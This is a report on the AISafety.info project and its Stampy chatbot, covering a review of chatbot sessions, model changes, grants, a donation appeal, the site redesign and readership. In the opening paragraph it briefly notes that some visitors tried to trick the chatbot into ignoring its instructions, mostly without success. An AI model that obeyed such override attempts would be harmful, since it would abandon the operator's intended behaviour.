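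A small number of visitors from outside the field typed sincere questions about technical ideas or how to start working on AI safety. A chatbot has the most to offer these visitors over a fixed list, and the reviewer thought the replies they got were satisfactory. Others asked Stampy about itself or tried to trick it into ignoring its instructions, without much success. A few wrote in languages other than English and seemed content with the result, even though the library is mostly English and the team had no translated site to send them to.

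The review also found that some questions produced an error message or no reply, while others got an answer that referred to "the sources provided" when there were none. The reviewer traced nearly all the strange replies to a single bug, in which the program's summary of the earlier conversation also included the newest question. The reviewer believed that a fix was in place or on its way. A visitor who typed a standard question could also get a generated answer even though the site had a human-written one. The reviewer suggested matching typed questions to the existing list by meaning, as the website's search box already did.

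The review is weak evidence. It is unsigned and doesn't give the number of sessions, and many of the early sessions were the developers' own tests. The recordings did not show everything on visitors' screens. Most importantly, the reviewer judged the answers by reading them and did not report checking them against their sources, so the review provides little evidence of how often the citations were wrong. Its findings on visitors' behaviour are more reliable, because anyone can see when a visitor leaves after a few seconds. They suggest that most visitors depended on the suggested questions, and therefore on the quality of the answers the volunteers had written.

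### Later versions

The prototype ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, an inexpensive OpenAI model. In 2024 a developer said the team would probably move to Anthropic's Claude 3, and offered researchers a private version in which they could choose the model and write their own instructions. By that summer the public chatbot was using Claude. It sometimes introduced itself as Claude, which the reviewer assumed the team did not want. The team also replaced OpenAI's embedding model with one from Voyage AI. It is unclear which language model the chatbot uses in late 2026.

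The best account of Stampy's progress in 2025 comes from a discussion with a competitor, Samin. That October, *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (Samin, 2025) presented a chatbot designed to persuade ordinary people that AI might kill everyone. It asks for a visitor's age and profession to adapt its arguments. Samin thought Stampy was good at finding human-written answers but did badly on very unusual questions, which the volunteers had built it to answer. He had shared details of his system with them but said it did not suit their purpose, because they wanted a chatbot that could link to sources and he wanted one that could argue.

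A member of the AISafety.info team replied that Stampy had become much better at unusual questions, especially in a public test version. He conceded that its answers were too dense for an average reader and that the team had not managed to make it act curious about what people already believed. Both men had a stake in the comparison, and neither offered test results. But they agreed about the difference in purpose, and the team's choice seems right for a reference site, because readers can check sourced claims more easily than unsourced persuasive arguments.

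The team also promised a version for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. In the Stampy's AI Safety Info fundraiser *Keep Stampy Alive*, the team committed to finishing "an improved chatbot that MIRI is happy with", but did not explain what would satisfy MIRI. MIRI argues that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would very probably kill everyone, while the website's editors try to represent all the major positions among safety researchers, so a chatbot that satisfied one might not have satisfied the other. Neither MIRI nor the team appears to have announced that the work was finished. The test version of October 2025 may have been part of it.

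## Funding, leadership and readership, 2023 to 2026

Around the time of the soft launch in October 2023, the team applied for donations on Manifund, a website where people can fund individual projects. The application, AISafety.info's *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, is the clearest account of who ran the site. Miles was to be the site's quality control manager, and the team did not want to send his YouTube audience there until he thought it was good enough.

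Steven Kaas led a remote group of five to ten paid writers and developed ways to keep the answers accurate and engaging. The volunteer plex, who had once given out invitations to the Discord server, had managed communities for more than ten years and had held the project together for two and a half years. Chris Canal, whose background was in start-ups, software management and machine learning, was to lead the developers and improve the site by studying how visitors used it. Until then, the developers had worked on the site in their free time.

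Nobody on this list was chief executive. The team hoped to hire one, along with paid developers, if it raised enough money. It is unclear who leads the project in late 2026. The team describes itself only as "a global team of specialists and volunteers" on the redesigned AISafety.info's page *What is this site about?*

### The legal host

Ashgro, a nonprofit, is the project's legal home and fiscal sponsor. Many foundations prefer to give to registered charities, and a group of Discord volunteers is not one. A fiscal sponsor accepts grants on the group's behalf, holds the money, and pays its staff and bills, so the volunteers don't have to set up and run their own charity.

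Ashgro does the same for several other AI safety groups. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants mainly on behalf of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, also lists Ashgro as the receiving charity for AI Safety Camp, where the Alignment Research Dataset began. Ashgro's founder previously ran AI Safety Support, which helped people enter the field and closed because of burnout and a lack of funds.

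### Grants from 2023 to 2025

By the time of the Manifund application, the project had received about $46,000 from Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens and $54,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which uses donations to fund work on long-term risks. Both grants paid for writing fellowships. At $7,500 for three months' full-time work, the combined total of roughly $100,000 would have covered about 13 places, somewhat more than two cohorts of five.

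Lightspeed Grants, a programme financed largely by Tallinn, had offered another $75,000 for an additional fellowship but had not accepted a larger application for a team of developers. The team had also just applied to Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, but the result is unclear.

Lightspeed awarded more than it first offered. In its results for the second half of the year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) listed $99,000 from Lightspeed for Stampy's AI Safety Info, with $75,000 in the first instalment and $24,000 in the second. It separately listed $97,000 for "Miles AI Safety Info", all in the second instalment. The fund did not explain this entry, but the name suggests the same website, and the money may have been for the developers. If both awards were for the site, Lightspeed committed $196,000, almost twice what the project had received before. The original offer was for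 a fellowship that probably never took place, so the team may have used the money to keep its existing writers.

Miles also received $121,575 from the Long-Term Future Fund for his own work, paid through Ashgro, according to *May 2023 to March 2024*, a report on the fund's grants (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024). The award included a one-year stipend of $71,000 and about $50,000 for contractors and other expenses. The money was for videos, podcasts, advice to researchers, the online community and AISafety.info, but the fund's managers did not say how much was for the website.

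The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $60,000 for the project in its 2024 round. In 2025, it recommended $91,000 for Alignment Ecosystem Development and nothing for the site.

### "Keep Stampy Alive"

At some point the team nearly ran out of money and opened an appeal on the donation site Every.org with the words "Stampy is about to die". It usually spent about $12,000 a month but had cut this to $6,000 and was working with what it called a skeleton crew. It asked for $40,000, which it expected to last three to four months. That estimate assumes a return to usual spending, since at $6,000 a month the money would have lasted more than six months.

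The team had already promised to finish the chatbot for MIRI and a video with Miles. With more money it wanted to make short videos, translate articles, hold outreach summits and turn the chatbot into an assistant that helps people reason well. These plans were ambitious for a project close to shutting down. They may also have weakened the appeal, because a donor who only wanted to keep the existing answers online and up to date could not tell how much that would cost.

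The appeal raised about 1 per cent of its goal, or roughly one day of the project's usual spending. Stampy's AI Safety Info had raised $375 from five supporters by February 2026, and a copy of the appeal from May shows $395. The total is weak evidence of how much readers valued the site, because it is unclear how many saw the appeal.

The date of the appeal is also uncertain. The page is undated, and some accounts put the appeal in 2024 without giving a reason. The grants would fit an appeal in late 2024 or 2025, because the $60,000 recommended in 2024 would have paid for only five months at the usual rate, and the fund's next round included nothing for the site.

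Other funders in the field did not fill the gap. Manifund gives budgets to people it calls regrantors, who choose which projects to support. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants from April 2025 to June 2026, none to AISafety.info. In June 2025 one regrantor, Gavin Leech, funded Apart Research, the volunteers' partner in the 2023 write-a-thons. He compared Apart with four other projects that bring newcomers into the field, including AISafety.info, and said three of the four also struggled to get money from institutions. He did not say which three, but the appeal suggests that AISafety.info was one.

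The project survived into 2026, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed two sets of grant recommendations for it, this time on behalf of both Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. One set came to $30,000 and the other to $132,000, and the fund gave no reason for the division. Together they would pay for more than 13 months at the usual rate.

The larger set also included another $26,000 from Tallinn, which was probably a matching pledge. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* describes a scheme in which a funder promises to match outside donations up to a fixed amount. If the rate were two dollars for every dollar donated, the team would have to raise $13,000 elsewhere to collect the full pledge, more than 30 times what the appeal had brought in by May.

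The recommendations are good evidence that the project was still operating in 2026, but they do not show how much new work the team was doing by the end of the year.

### The redesign and the planned launch

In 2023 the team planned to redesign the site using A/B testing, which compares how visitors respond to different versions of a page. The team wanted to learn which ways of presenting information made it easier to understand and share. Its announcements include no results from any such tests. The redesign did change the site's introduction for newcomers from a collection of questions to a continuous argument.

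AISafety.info's *A case for AI safety* opens with the claim that AI smarter than humans may arrive soon and could cause human extinction. According to its short summary, companies are racing to build such systems, and experts think they may succeed within a decade. The companies grow these systems instead of building them piece by piece, meaning that a training process sets each system's internal numbers and no programmer writes its rules, so nobody knows how the finished systems work. The summary adds that experts disagree about whether people will lose control of these systems and that humanity has no plan.

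The article then describes how computers beat the world's best chess and Go players. These examples are a better start for a beginner than the vague text that drew complaints at the soft launch.

The team also posted a series of introductory articles on the Effective Altruism Forum and asked for comments. One article responds to the common intuition that even if AI can become vastly smarter than people, this will take centuries. In AISafety.info's example, the effective computing power available to AI starts at the equivalent of one human brain and grows tenfold every year. After ten years, it equals ten billion brains, more than the number of people alive. The arithmetic is correct, and it shows how AI could become vastly smarter than people much sooner than the intuition suggests. That conclusion depends on growth continuing at the same rate for a decade and on more computing power producing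 more intelligence.

The articles build on one another, so a reader can follow them in order to a clear end, which the older question pages did not have. But writers now choose the order in which a newcomer learns the ideas, and a reader with a specific doubt may have to read several pages before it comes up.

The collection has grown little since the soft launch, from 280 published answers to the "300+ other articles" advertised in the new series. This suggests that the hundreds of unfinished drafts were not moving quickly towards publication, though the total doesn't reflect time spent rewriting old answers.

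It is less clear whether the full launch ever happened. Kaas had planned a "hard launch", a video for Miles's YouTube audience. By the time the Long-Term Future Fund reviewed Miles's grant in 2024, he had released one very long video after a year of publishing nothing on his channel. According to Zhang and colleagues, it summarized recent events in AI and explained why he had made so few videos. It may have sent some viewers to the site, but it was not the launch Kaas had described. The video promised in the appeal may have been the launch video, though the team did not say what it was about.

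### How many people read it

In the summer of 2023, a team member estimated that the site had about 20,000 unique visitors a month across its web addresses, though someone who used both a phone and a laptop may have been counted twice. The team expected the number to rise sharply once Miles promoted the site.

That autumn, Rachel Weinberg asked on the Manifund page how many people used the site, how long they stayed and what sort of people they were. Kaas reported 15,000 unique visitors in the previous 30 days, excluding any from the soft launch. He cautioned that the figure was a poor guide to longer-term traffic, because the team had been working on the front page and the answers and had made little effort to attract readers. He gave no figures for how long people stayed. The apparent fall from 20,000 may not be real, since the earlier figure combined several addresses and the later one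 may not have.

A typical video by Miles gets between 100,000 and 200,000 views, according to Zhang and colleagues. At 15,000 visitors a month, the site would take roughly seven to thirteen months to get as many visitors as one video gets views. The comparison is rough because one person can watch a video twice, and a visitor may read for an hour or leave after a few seconds. Still, it shows how much the site stood to gain from a launch on Miles's channel and to lose from a delay.

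If the project spent $12,000 in a month with 15,000 visitors, it paid roughly 80 cents per visitor. That is cheap if even a few visitors go on to work in the field, but expensive if most only glance at one page. Both visitor figures predate the chatbot, the redesign and the widespread use of general chatbots to answer the same questions, so they are unreliable for estimating readership in 2026.

### Partners and funders

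The AISafety.info team expected other groups to bring in readers. The Campaign for AI Safety, an advocacy group, had approached the team about using its material on social media, and a rebuilt AISafety.com, a separate directory of resources for the field, was to do the same. The team planned an interface that would let such sites embed its search, and its developers later provided one. Kaas also mentioned two upcoming partnerships and said the project would probably appear in an article on the news site Vox. He thought text had some advantages over video because the team could cover more topics, add more links and reach people who prefer to read.

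Funders were more enthusiastic about Miles's videos than about the website. The Long-Term Future Fund, his first significant funder, was happy with his progress, but Zhang thought his other projects were probably less valuable than his channel. Zhang acknowledged that this was hard to assess because some of that work was private advice to researchers. The manager who led the evaluation still considered the other projects well worth funding compared with the weakest applications the fund accepted.

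The same managers disagreed more strongly about a grant of $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which contributed to about 15 projects, including AISafety.info. Two of the managers who examined the application in detail did not think it met the fund's standard. Some worried that the group was taking on too many projects, and that newcomers who met AI safety through its work might form a poor impression of the whole field. This criticism matters most for a site like AISafety.info, which is meant to be the first place beginners go, though Zhang and colleagues did not direct it at that site in particular.

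The grant passed in a vote. Oliver Habryka supported it, though he was not especially excited by any single project in the group. Many people had told him that the group's organisers had helped them in small ways, and he believed that good infrastructure often works like this. He gave the example of plex helping to moderate Miles's Discord server, which he thought made the videos more effective at informing people about AI safety.

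### One community's view

The editors set out to reflect the views of AI safety researchers, so a sceptic can object that the site presents one community's opinion as settled. The objection is stronger against the redesigned site because the editors now use an essay to argue for a thesis, whereas a list of questions lets readers pursue their own doubts.

*A case for AI safety* only partly answers the objection. Its summary acknowledges that experts disagree about whether people will lose control of AI and whether this would be fatal. It states other steps of its argument with more certainty. A heading describes human-level AI as "approaching rapidly", and the summary attributes the forecast of a decade to "experts" without mentioning those who expect it to take longer. The pace of progress since 2023 has made short forecasts easier to defend, but it has not settled the dispute about control,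 on which the conclusion depends.

In its Manifund application, the AISafety.info team raised the related worry that the project could do harm if views common among safety researchers turned out to be wrong or confused and led readers to make bad decisions. It added that even correct views could have the wrong effect. The leader of a company or government might accept that AI will be enormously powerful but not that it is hard to align, and conclude that they should build it before anyone else does.

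In reply, the team argued that better public understanding of the risk improves the chance of a good outcome under many assumptions about how AI will develop. It also planned to consult more experts. The argument is reasonable if readers take in the whole case, but it doesn't address the worry about those who absorb only half of it. This is a practical problem because visitors to the chatbot often left after a few seconds. The new article helps a little, because its summary puts the claim that nobody understands these systems directly after the claim that they may arrive soon.

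### The server in 2026

The best evidence of how active Miles's Discord server is in December 2026 is the AISafety.com directory, which rated it "very active" in March 2026. That rating is nine months old and not independent, because Alignment Ecosystem Development maintains the directory and plex, a member of that group, helped to moderate the server. A count of messages or regular members would be better evidence. It is also unclear how much of the current activity concerns the website and how much is general conversation about AI.
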